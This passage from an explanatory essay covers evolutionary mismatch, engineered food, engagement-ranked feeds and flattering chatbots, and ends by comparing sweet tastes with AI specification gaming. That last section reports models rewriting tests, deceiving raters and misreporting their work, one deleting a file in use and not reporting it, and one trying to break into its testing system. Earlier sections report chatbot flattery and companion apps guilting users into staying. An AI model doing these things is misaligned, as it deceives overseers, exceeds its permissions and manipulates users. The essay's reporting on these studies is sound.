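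Other firms may have copied successful recipes, as expected if they were all searching for what sold. But the tobacco companies may have bought brands that already made salty foods, such as crackers and processed cheese, without changing the recipes much. Researchers would need to compare the same products before and after each purchase to separate these explanations. Fazzino told the University of Kansas that the data cannot show what the companies intended.

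Competition has not made foods equally hyperpalatable everywhere. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* compared 17 countries and found that American foods were more likely to be hyperpalatable than foods from most of the others, while Italian and German foods were much less likely to be. The study does not establish why, but the search for products that sell can evidently produce different results depending on local tastes, prices and rules.

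### What people click and what they endorse

Clicks are easier to collect than taste ratings but can be harder to interpret. Someone may stop to read an insulting post and still wish there were fewer such posts. Economists call preferences inferred from behavior "revealed preferences" and preferences people report when asked "stated preferences."

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter, now X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets partly by how likely a user was to reply, share or linger. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users then judged both sets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations,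 a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What users judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like these, political tweets | −0.18 |

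Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, the algorithm therefore raised engagement by showing users material they wanted less. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which is evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement generally gives people what they don't want.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets users said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore give them a more one-sided view of politics. The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged tweets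 at only one moment, so the study could not measure how ranking changes what people write over the years.

Researchers can also test what people endorse by offering them a way to restrain themselves. In a study of about 2,000 American smartphone users, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave some participants an app for setting their own daily limits. It reduced their use of social media and similar apps by an average of 16% over 12 weeks, although they were free to set no limit. The researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, with the rest due to other causes, including enjoyment. The 31% figure depends on their economic model, but the voluntary limits are direct evidence that many people use these apps more than they want to.

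### A simulation of engineered attractions

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses a small simulated world to illustrate how a search for engagement could leave people worse off. Its agent has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualization. The agent always attends to its lowest unmet need. Squares on a grid satisfy these needs. Each square has a salience, which determines how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which determines how quickly it satisfies the need.

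In the supportive version, the more attractive a square is, the more it helps the agent. In the adversarial version, Lehman added squares that strongly attract an agent in need of belonging but satisfy the need slowly. Suppose the agent needs 12 units of belonging. An ordinary square that supplies 4 units per step meets this need in 3 steps, while an engineered square that supplies 1 unit per step takes 12. By then the agent may be hungry again and so never get to esteem. Agents spent longer at the squares in the adversarial version and had fewer of their needs met.

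Lehman then let a search algorithm redesign the supportive world. When the algorithm optimized for engagement, engagement and met needs rose together at first, but then the search filled the world with attractive squares that helped little, and fewer needs were met. When it optimized for meeting needs, it produced squares that were both attractive and effective.

The result illustrates the problem but isn't evidence about people, because it follows from how Lehman built the agent. The agent goes to the most attractive square it remembers and never learns that another square would help more, but a lonely person might notice after a month that scrolling hasn't helped, and call a friend.

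### Chatbots that learn to flatter

Many chatbots learn partly from human approval. In the usual method, people compare two answers and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55 times in 100. The second program will then score flattering answers slightly higher, and training for high scores can make the chatbot flatter users in every conversation, even though people preferred flattery only slightly.

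OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, released on April 25, 2025. The update praised poor ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's measurements before the release had been favorable, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It discovered the problem by reading complaints.

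Controlled studies suggest why approval ratings can mislead. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with more than 2,400 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Participants reported their intentions, so the study does not show how their relationships were affected. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer, which raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on several tasks.

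Companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, come closer to Lehman's engineered squares. The evidence on whether they meet people's needs is mixed:

- **Short-term relief.** Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did.
- **Pressure to stay.** De Freitas and other colleagues (2025) also found that popular companion apps often answered a goodbye with guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people talking for longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger, and also made them more inclined to quit the app.
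- **Effects over a month.** Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but lonely people may simply have used it more.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this last problem in trials with about 3,500 people, who were randomly assigned to chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. People found a moderate degree most appealing, as they do with sugar. After a month, they showed signs of attachment, but the conversations had not detectably improved their psychological or social health. This is the best evidence so far that a companion chatbot can appeal to people without helping them, though a month is too short to rule out slower benefits or harms.

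### The case for trusting buyers

Defenders of consumer choice reply that markets also search for things that are good for people. A firm can profit by selling low-sugar products to customers who want them. Moss reports that in 1999 Stephen Sanger, then head of General Mills, told other food executives that his company offered low-sugar and whole-grain products but people mostly bought what tasted good. In research for Prego, Moskowitz found that about a third of Americans wanted extra-chunky spaghetti sauce, which no company was selling. This search served a real preference, and the sauce sold very well.

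Buyers also learn from experience. When the maker of Dr Pepper launched a drink called Red Fusion, customers disliked it and did not buy it again. People can avoid a food if they feel unwell after eating it, and users leave apps that annoy them. A firm that plans to stay in business therefore has a reason to care about more than the first purchase.

The strongest version of the reply is that even addictive purchases may show what people want. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that a person can become addicted rationally. Using a drug makes the person want it more later and may do harm, but someone who foresees this can still decide it is worthwhile. The theory predicts that people will cut down as soon as they expect the price to rise. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported this pattern in American cigarette sales.

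That test turned out to be weak. Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed in 2004 that the same kind of analysis makes milk, eggs and oranges look addictive. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi had pointed out a deeper problem in 2001: people can look ahead and still act against their own plans. Suppose smoking a cigarette brings 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of harm later. Someone who weighs both fully will refuse. Someone who counts everything in the future at half its value will smoke, because 5 is more than 4. But the day before, both are in the future, so the same person compares 2.5 with 4 and plans not to smoke. Such a person would also respond to an expected price rise.

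The economist Robert Sugden defends consumer choice without assuming that people are rational. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he accepts that someone may buy cake when it is at the front of a display and fruit when the fruit is there. He denies that the person must have a hidden, consistent preference that makes one of these choices a mistake. People may value being free to get what they want at the time, whatever that turns out to be, and economists and regulators have no mandate to overrule them. On this view, when people's clicks differ from their survey answers, the difference does not show which reflects what they really want.

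George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue the opposite in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They accept that competition gives people what they will pay for, but see this as the problem. If customers have a weakness that a firm can profit from, some firm will find it, and an honest rival that holds back will lose sales. They imagine capuchin monkeys with money to spend and people who profit from selling to them. The monkeys would get plenty of what they chose, including sweets that made them ill. Akerlof and Shiller argue that human customers also often buy what a monkey on their shoulder wants instead of what is good for them.

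The book supports this mostly with examples, from cinnamon buns to financial products, and does not measure how often exploitation outweighs the benefits of trade. By the same argument, if people want help to eat less or put down their phones, a firm can profit from selling that too. Much depends on whether buyers can tell which products help them. They learn quickly that a soft drink tastes bad, but they have far more trouble connecting diabetes at 50 with thousands of drinks over the previous 30 years.

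Learning may not be enough even when people know what they want. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that college students would need about $59 each to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students kept it. But on average, they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up. Many stayed on the app partly because others did, so their use did not show that they were glad it existed. This case is a problem for Sugden's view, because no student acting alone could choose what most of them preferred.

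### What the courts have decided

Courts have begun to consider whether firms are responsible for the results of these searches. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July and YouTube appealed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

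According to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. This finding goes further than the argument about search, which does not require anyone to be careless. But the verdict concerned harm to one person, and it does not establish how often social media harms its users or whether it does so by exploiting evolved rewards.

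Food companies have done better in court. Brian Martinez sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and others in December 2024, blaming ultra-processed food for his type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease. Zimmerman (2026), in *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*, reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the case permanently because he could not show that the companies' products had caused his illnesses. The ruling concerned causation in one man's case and did not settle whether such foods are addictive.

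San Francisco's city attorney brought a different kind of case in December 2025, on behalf of the people of California. It accuses several large food companies of knowingly marketing addictive food with the intent of "hacking human biological instincts". Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, argues that this focus on taste is a mistake and that foods' effects on metabolism matter more. The parties first disputed which court should hear the case. It stayed in state court, and O'Brien (2026), in *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*, reports that in August a judge refused to make the companies pay the city's costs of keeping it there.

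## Objections to mismatch explanations and how to test them

Bryce Martinez lost his case against the food companies because he could not show that their products had made him ill. A mismatch explanation of his diabetes would need that evidence, as well as evidence that natural selection favored a trait in a specified past environment, that the environment then changed in a specified way, and that the trait now does harm.

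Many modern harms are not evolutionary mismatches. Car crashes, for example, kill people in an environment our ancestors never encountered, but we can explain the deaths without appealing to a trait that was once useful.

### What counts as evidence

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set three criteria for diseases:

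- The condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in one closer to the ancestral environment.
- The difference depends on some identifiable feature of the environment, such as diet or exercise.
- A known mechanism connects the change to the condition. In genetic terms, this means finding a variant that selection maintained in the past and that now raises the risk of disease.

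Heart disease meets the first two fairly well. It is rare among people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, and they get 5 to 10 times as much physical activity as people in industrial countries. Exercise makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation, so it can protect the heart even if, as the energy studies suggest, it explains little about who becomes fat.

The third criterion is much harder to meet, and Lea and colleagues know of only a handful of clear cases. The best involves the gene *APOL1*. Some of its variants protect people against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in parts of Africa. African Americans who carry them have a higher risk of kidney disease. Suppose a variant saves 3 carriers in 100 from the parasite but gives 1 in 100 kidney failure. It then helps a net 2 carriers in 100 where the parasite is common, but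 harms 1 in 100 in Chicago, where there is no parasite.

In this example, the variant harms kidneys everywhere, but its benefit disappears in the new environment. A mismatch can therefore arise even when the new environment causes no new damage. The real variants may work the same way, since Rasheed Gbadegesin and colleagues reported in 2024 that they are also associated with kidney disease in Ghana and Nigeria.

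### Turkana herders and their urban relatives

Researchers can't examine the health of people who lived 20,000 years ago, so they study living people whose way of life is closer to that of the past. Comparing these people with Americans makes it hard to separate the effects of way of life from those of ancestry, because the two groups differ in both. The Turkana of northwest Kenya allow a better comparison because they share similar ancestry but live in different ways. Many still herd camels, cattle and goats in a near-desert and live largely on milk, meat and blood. Others have given up herding but stay in the same remote region, and some have moved to cities.

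Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health*, examined 1,226 Turkana adults in 44 places. They took up to ten measurements from each person, including blood pressure, blood fats and waist size, and counted how many of that person's measurements were past the cutoff doctors use as a sign of disease.

| Group | Average share of measurements past the cutoff |
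|---|---|
| Herders | 4.0% |
| Rural Turkana who no longer herd | 6.8% |
| Urban Turkana | 13.4% |
| US adults | 38.8% |

None of the herders had obesity. Urban Turkana had an average body mass index (weight adjusted for height) nearly 10% higher than the herders'. Rural Turkana who had stopped herding ate far more sugar, bread and cooking oil than the herders, but the two rural groups did not differ significantly on any single health measurement. Lea and colleagues conclude that health declines only once lifestyle has changed past some threshold. The table fits a gradual decline almost as well, because the two rural groups did differ on the combined score.

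Diet explained part of the gap between city and country, but population density and type of work generally explained more. Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, found the same pattern in nearly 3,700 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia. In both groups, housing, electricity and possessions predicted health better than diet did. People with electricity may move less, or may have been buying processed food for longer. People may also report whether they have electricity more accurately than they recall what they ate. *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient* (2026) supports the first explanation, since the more active Orang Asli were healthier on many of the same measures. But moving to a city changes many things at once, and nobody has yet established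 which change does the most harm.

The genetic evidence is suggestive but incomplete. *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya* (Lea, Caldas and colleagues, 2025) reports eight regions with signs of recent selection in the genomes of 308 Turkana and 59 of their neighbors. One lies near *STC1*, a gene that the kidney uses more during dehydration. Selection near this gene is plausible because 89% of the herders tested were at least mildly dehydrated. Two blood markers of kidney function also differ between herders and urban Turkana, as one might expect if an adaptation to drought and a meat-heavy diet no longer suited its carriers. But the researchers have not identified the variant that selection favored, so they cannot test whether its carriers do worse in cities. The markers might also differ simply because city dwellers eat less meat, since one marker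 is urea, which the body makes from protein.

The herders are also an imperfect stand-in for people of the past. Their ancestors took up herding only 5,000 to 8,000 years ago, and they now buy grain and sugar. The people who left for the cities may have differed from those who stayed, and the researchers measured each person only once. A life closer to the ancestral one also doesn't guarantee good health. *Socioeconomic status effects on health vary between rural and urban Turkana* (Lea, Waigwa and colleagues, 2021) reports that a third of the herders with the fewest animals had recently had chest pain, compared with 8% of those with the most.

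The Turkana studies therefore give good evidence that city life harms heart and metabolic health among people of similar ancestry, but they don't yet show that a formerly useful trait is responsible.

### Three explanations of obesity

Obesity is the most familiar supposed mismatch, and biologists disagree about which trait, if any, selection favored. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel suggested that genes for diabetes had once been "thrifty", because they helped people store energy in good times and survive famine. The biologist John Speakman argued in 2007 that obesity can be explained without such an advantage. In his account, predators once kept our ancestors lean because fat animals are easier prey. After humans had weapons and fire, mutations that raised the upper limit on body fat did little harm, so their frequency changed by chance, a process called genetic drift.

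Daniel Nettle, Clare Andrews and Melissa Bateson proposed in 2017 that fat is insurance against food shortages, and that people inherit a flexible rule to store more of it when food seems uncertain. Suppose that extra fat lowers a person's yearly chance of survival by 1 percentage point, and that a shortage kills 10% of lean people but only 2% of fat ones. Extra fat then improves survival overall if shortages come in more than one year out of eight, since 8 points times one-eighth is 1 point. If the body can track this risk, people should stay lean where shortages are rarer.

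| | Thrifty genes | Drift | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most when food is cheap? | People who inherited genes that famine favored | People who happened to inherit a high limit on fat | People who are unsure of their next meals |
| What should genes for fatness look like? | Selection should have left traces | Mostly no traces of selection | No firm prediction, since circumstances matter more |

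Speakman's main objection to thrifty genes is that selection should have finished the job. In a simple model, each copy of a favored variant leaves 1 + *s* copies for every copy that the alternative leaves. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the variant's share of all copies at the start, its share after *t* generations, *p<sub>t</sub>*, is given by

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A gene variant with a selective advantage of 1% (*s* = 0.01) rises from 1% of copies to 99% in about 920 generations, or 26,000 years. If famine had favored fat storage throughout human evolution, nearly everyone would now have the genes for it. Yet many people in rich countries stay thin.

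Andrew Prentice and colleagues replied in 2008 that famine became a serious threat only with farming, and that it also drives selection by reducing births. Colette Berbesque and colleagues gave the first point some support in 2014, when they found that foragers have had less famine than farmers in similarly productive places. In the model, the same variant would rise in frequency from 1% to only about 26% in 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, which would leave plenty of thin people. So Speakman's objection works only against a thrifty gene that began to spread long before farming.

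The genetic evidence mostly supports Speakman. In 2016 Guanlin Wang and Speakman checked 115 variants linked to BMI and found signs of selection at nine, about as many as chance might produce. At five of these, selection had favored the leaner version. Finding few signs of selection is weak evidence for drift, though, because slight selection on many genes at once is hard to detect.

A form of the gene *CREBRF* found in Samoans does look thrifty. According to Lea and colleagues' 2023 review, it shows signs of past selection, makes cells in the laboratory store more fat and use less energy, and raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold. But it also lowers the risk of diabetes 1.6-fold, and diabetes was the disease Neel set out to explain.

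The best evidence for the insurance hypothesis comes from experiments in which animals put on fat after researchers restricted their access to food. In people, Nettle and colleagues combined 125 studies and found that those who worried about getting enough food were more likely to be heavy, but only among women in high-income countries. Poor women there may also eat cheap, energy-dense food for reasons unrelated to insurance. In Kenya, by contrast, wealthier urban Turkana are heavier than poorer ones, and *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health* (2023) reports more body fat among higher-status Daasanach, another herding people. People who can't get enough food can't store it as fat, so these results don't refute the hypothesis, but they limit what it explains.

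All three accounts need cheap, plentiful food to explain why obesity has become common so recently, but they differ on whether obesity is a mismatch. It is a mismatch if Neel was right, but not strictly one if Speakman is right, because in his account selection never favored the capacity to become obese. In the insurance account, it is a mismatch only if worry about food no longer predicts a dangerous shortage. Drift is currently the best fit for most of the known genes, and insurance may explain part of the weight gain in one large group, but neither has enough evidence to be a general explanation.

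### Which past, and how fast can people change?

In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons objected to the idea of a single ancestral environment. Human ancestors lived on coasts, in deserts and beside glaciers, so the claim that people are adapted to "the Stone Age" is very vague. Irons proposed asking which features of the environment matter to a particular adaptation. Tooby and Cosmides had already defined the ancestral environment as a weighted composite of past conditions, so the objection applies more to popular writing than to their theory.

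In the 2020 study, Lea and colleagues point out that present-day foragers have no better heart and metabolic health than herders or small-scale farmers, whose ways of getting food are only about 12,000 years old. This counts against the case for diets that supposedly restore what early humans ate. It counts less against a mismatch claim about exercise, because all three ways of life involve plenty of it.

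In *Paleofantasy* (2013), the biologist Marlene Zuk criticized the assumption that people have hardly evolved since the Stone Age. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. Many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals retain this ability for life because of mutations that spread within the last 10,000 years. Estimates of the mutations' selective advantage range from 4% to 6% per generation, and the estimate for the *STC1* region of the genome in the Turkana is about 4%.

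In the model above, a variant with a 4% advantage goes from 1% of copies to half in about 117 generations, or 3,300 years. That is fast enough for many populations to have adapted to farming. But in the five generations or so since soft drinks went on sale, the same variant would have gone from 1% to only 1.2%. Zuk's point is therefore a good reason to doubt mismatches with milk or grain, but not with smartphones. Fast evolution can also create mismatches, because a population closely adapted to a desert loses more by leaving it.

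### People build their own surroundings

Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown (2006) questioned whether humans lag behind their environment at all. Animals alter their surroundings, as beavers do by building dams. Biologists call this niche construction, and people do it more than any other species. Heating houses and storing grain lets a species that evolved in the tropics live in Norway. Laland and Brown argued that people mostly build places that suit their evolved traits, and they cited the enormous growth of the human population as evidence that most human behavior has remained adaptive.

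Critics who cite niche construction are right that mismatch cannot be the normal condition of a species that went from a few million people to eight billion. But people build to satisfy their preferences, which are only proxies for fitness. A warm house satisfies the wish for comfort and also keeps a baby alive, while a sweet shop satisfies the taste for sugar whether or not its customers need energy. Builders also often have different goals from users, as food companies do. Niche construction should therefore reduce mismatch where satisfying a preference still helps people survive, and may increase it where it no longer does. Population growth is also evidence about fitness, so it cannot show that people avoid diseases that mostly strike after their children have grown up.

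### Explanations that come too easily

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists could invent a past use for almost any trait and then treat the story as an explanation. Mismatch explanations make this even easier because they can cover traits that are useless or harmful today. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025) lists abundant food, inactivity, overly clean surroundings and artificial light at night among the differences between modern life and the past. Each may cause disease, but being new is not enough to make it a cause. *Mind the gap* (2024) introduces a questionnaire that scores how mismatched a person's lifestyle is. If people with high scores are unhealthy, that shows that certain habits accompany poor health, but not that selection once favored the traits behind them.

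Mismatch explanations can be tested by making predictions that could fail, and at least one popular mismatch hypothesis has failed such a test. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) distinguishes mismatch between a species' past and present environments from mismatch within one lifetime. According to the lifetime version, a child's body prepares for the conditions it meets early on, so someone who grows up with little food and then moves to a place with plenty should be especially prone to disease.

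Many Turkana have made that move. If the hypothesis were right, the effect of city life on their health would depend on where they were born, but the 2020 study found that it did not. People born in more crowded places had larger waists and higher BMI wherever they lived as adults, and the effects of birthplace and present home added together. *Two Different Mismatches* (2022) likewise finds that human evidence so far favors accumulated stress over a mismatch within a lifetime, although animal experiments have supported the mismatch. The human studies are correlational, so they could be missing an effect that experiments can detect.

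### Supernormal stimuli in a species with culture

The philosophers De Block and Du Laing argued in 2010 that anyone who applies the idea of superstimuli to people should start from newer theories of how animals respond to stimuli. They point out that writers who call pornography or junk food a superstimulus usually rely on Lorenz and Tinbergen's early theory of instinct, in which an inborn "releasing mechanism" responds to a specific "sign stimulus" and sets off a stereotyped action. Ethologists have since dropped most of this theory, because learning and motivation affect even simple responses.

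That advice is good, but it weakens the case for supernormal stimuli less than it may seem to. Gull chicks still peck more at the banded rod, and an explanation based on generalization gradients doesn't require a lock-and-key mechanism. The advice does undermine the assumption that an exaggerated cue triggers an automatic response in people.

Their second argument is more serious. A gull cannot make a giant egg, show other gulls how to make one or warn them against it, but people invent sweets, pass on the recipes, and create fasts, taxes and rules about when children may have dessert. Culture can even reverse a preference, as when adults learn to enjoy bitter coffee. The strength of a cue is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to it, and two societies with the same evolved tastes and technology may eat very differently.

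De Block and Du Laing also concede that overeating sugary and fatty food may not be a good example of supernormal stimulation, because the problem may be in how the body controls appetite. The feeding trials have since given that doubt some support, because energy density and texture mattered more in them than pleasure did.

### Low fertility

Obesity mostly harms health, but having few children reduces fitness itself. At 2023 birth rates, a South Korean woman would have 0.72 children on average, about a third of what is needed to keep the population steady. If evolved minds were good at pursuing fitness, large families should be common in rich, safe societies.

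According to the mismatch account, people evolved sexual desire, a wish for status and tenderness toward babies, which together used to be enough to produce children. Contraception has separated sex from birth, and pursuing status now takes years of education and work. Contraceptive technology cannot fully explain falling birth rates, because the French rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before modern contraceptives existed.

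In the 1940s, the ornithologist David Lack argued that a bird that lays too many eggs may raise fewer healthy young than one that lays a moderate number. The adaptive account applies this idea to people. Parents who have two children and educate them well might end up with more grandchildren than parents who have four.

This account predicts that people with smaller families will have at least as many descendants, and the evidence has gone against it. Suppose children from two-child families have 2 children each and children from four-child families have 1.8. The smaller family then has 4 grandchildren and the larger one 7.2. To match the larger family, the two children would need to have 3.6 children each, twice as many as the four do. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues found in 1995 that men in New Mexico with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Anna Goodman and colleagues (2012)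 followed the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. Descendants of smaller families had higher incomes and better education, but there were fewer of them.

Defenders can reply that four generations are too few, because wealth might save a family line in a rare disaster. In the example, a disaster would have to kill 44% of the larger family's grandchildren and none of the smaller family's just to leave the two families with equal numbers. This could happen, but no one has shown that it happens often enough.

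In the 2021 study, Lea and colleagues compared Turkana herders with Turkana living in cities. Wealthier herders had more surviving children, at least among men, partly because richer men had more wives. In the cities, wealthier people had fewer surviving children, and the effect was stronger in women. About half of urban women used contraception, compared with fewer than 1% of herding women, but contraception explained only about 13% of the link between wealth and smaller families. The researchers had to measure herders' wealth in animals and city dwellers' wealth in possessions, and they counted children rather than later descendants. Even so, the reversal is what one would expect if people evolved to pursue wealth partly because it led to children, and it now often does not.

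### Working mechanisms with misleading inputs

Some psychologists now combine the two accounts. According to adaptive calibration, people share inherited mechanisms that adjust their behavior to local conditions, so differences between people need not be malfunctions. Salmon and Hehman (2026), in *Adaptive calibration in a world of human universals*, add that modern surroundings may give these mechanisms false information. Someone who sees hundreds of filtered faces online may form an unrealistic idea of the available partners, even though the mechanism behind that estimate works as it always did. They suggest that such errors could help explain low fertility, alongside economic, cultural and biological causes.

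On this account of family size, parents evolved to invest more in each child when skill and status bring benefits, and modern schooling and careers make those benefits seem almost unlimited. This explanation fits the Swedish results better than either simple account does, because the parents' investment did make their descendants more successful, though not more numerous. But it is harder to refute, because almost any behavior could be a correct response to some input. To test it, researchers need to say in advance which input matters and then change it.

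As their main example, Salmon and Hehman cite a 1989 experiment in which men who had seen pictures of very attractive women rated their partners as less attractive. Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues repeated it three times with larger samples and reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce the effect. Months on social media may still lead people to misjudge the dating market, but a few minutes of pictures do not seem to be enough to change how attractive men find their partners.

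Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of mismatch to whole societies in *Evolution of the polycrisis*. They borrow the term "evolutionary trap" from the study of animals and identify 14 traps for humanity, including overconsumption, misinformation and dependence on fossil fuels. They define a trap as something that starts out useful, harms human well-being or might do so later, and becomes hard to escape. Their measure of harm includes well-being as well as fitness, so a contented couple with no children would not be in a trap, but a society that could no longer care for its old people might be.

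Studies of mismatch often neglect what keeps a harmful practice going, such as money already spent on pipelines, and this approach draws attention to it. But its standard of proof is much lower than the one for animal traps. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues drew up their list in workshops at one research center, and predicted harm was enough for a practice to qualify.

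## How far the comparison with specification gaming holds

Writers on AI often treat a taste for sweets as a natural example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how one matches the parts of the two cases.

### Matching the parts

The simplest comparison puts natural selection in the place of the designer.

| Part | Evolved animal | Trained AI system |
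|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Natural selection | A designer |
| Goal | Fitness | What the designer wants |
| Proxy | The evolved reward function, such as pleasure in sweetness | A reward that the designer writes, or that a program learns from people's judgments |
| Learning | During the animal's life | During training |
| Result | Behavior | A policy, or rule for how to act |

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case of specification gaming from 2017. Researchers tried to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, using the approval of people who watched through a camera as the reward. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the viewers approved.

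Designers now often reward AI systems for results that a program can check, such as code that passes a set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys what can go wrong. A system may pad its answers because judges favor long ones, invent the reasoning behind an answer, exploit the biases of the program that grades it, or rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues trace all of these failures to compression. A reward reduces many things people care about to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same. Sweetness has the same weakness, since sugar and sucralose can taste equally sweet.

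AI models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, a model assigned to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

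These percentages depend on the tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. None of the figures measures how often systems cheat in ordinary use.

### What the two cases share

Both proxies formed under limited conditions. The human taste for sugar reflects only the foods that existed when it evolved, just as a reward learned from people's judgments reflects only the kinds of answers those people saw. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization pushes a system toward outputs that were rare in the examples used to learn the reward, and for which a high score no longer means good work. Similarly, sweetness stopped being a reliable sign of good food once foragers moved on to foods sweeter than any fruit.

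More search also tends to uncover such cases. Suppose each attempt at a hard programming task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the tests by a trick. A system that makes ten attempts will probably find neither. With 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding a trick but only a 39% chance of finding a correct solution.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking exercise that the institute had set up incorrectly, so that it had no honest solution. The model kept looking for another way and ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system.

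In the same research, every model that AISI tested tried to cheat, but more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Stronger search against a fixed reward should find more ways to exploit it, but developers also change the reward and the training from one model to the next.

### Nobody wrote the specification

AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. A gull that sits on a giant egg cannot cheat by that definition, because nobody gave it a task and natural selection has no intentions that an animal could violate.

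The best reply is that specification gaming does not require breaking a rule either. No rule required the claw to stay out of the camera's line of sight. A reward is formally hackable if a change can raise the proxy while lowering the true goal, and the gull's preference for large eggs meets that definition if fitness is taken as the true goal.

This reply is enough to defend the claim that in both cases a proxy has diverged from a goal, but it doesn't justify saying that a gull or a person "games" evolution. The two cases also still differ in how the goal is identified. The claw's designers could say what they wanted, whereas biologists choose fitness as the standard for the gull because it explains why the preference evolved.

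### People may side with the proxy

Most people would say that nothing has gone wrong when a couple use contraception to enjoy sex without having children. The couple endorse the proxy, sexual pleasure, and reject the supposed goal, reproduction. By contrast, a designer whose AI system passed tests without doing the work would still see a problem, even if the system preferred that outcome.

Yudkowsky uses contraception to make this point about AI. In his comparison, people stand in for the AI system. Their contentment is worrying because a system that understood what its designers wanted and still preferred something else would be harder to correct than one that had misunderstood.

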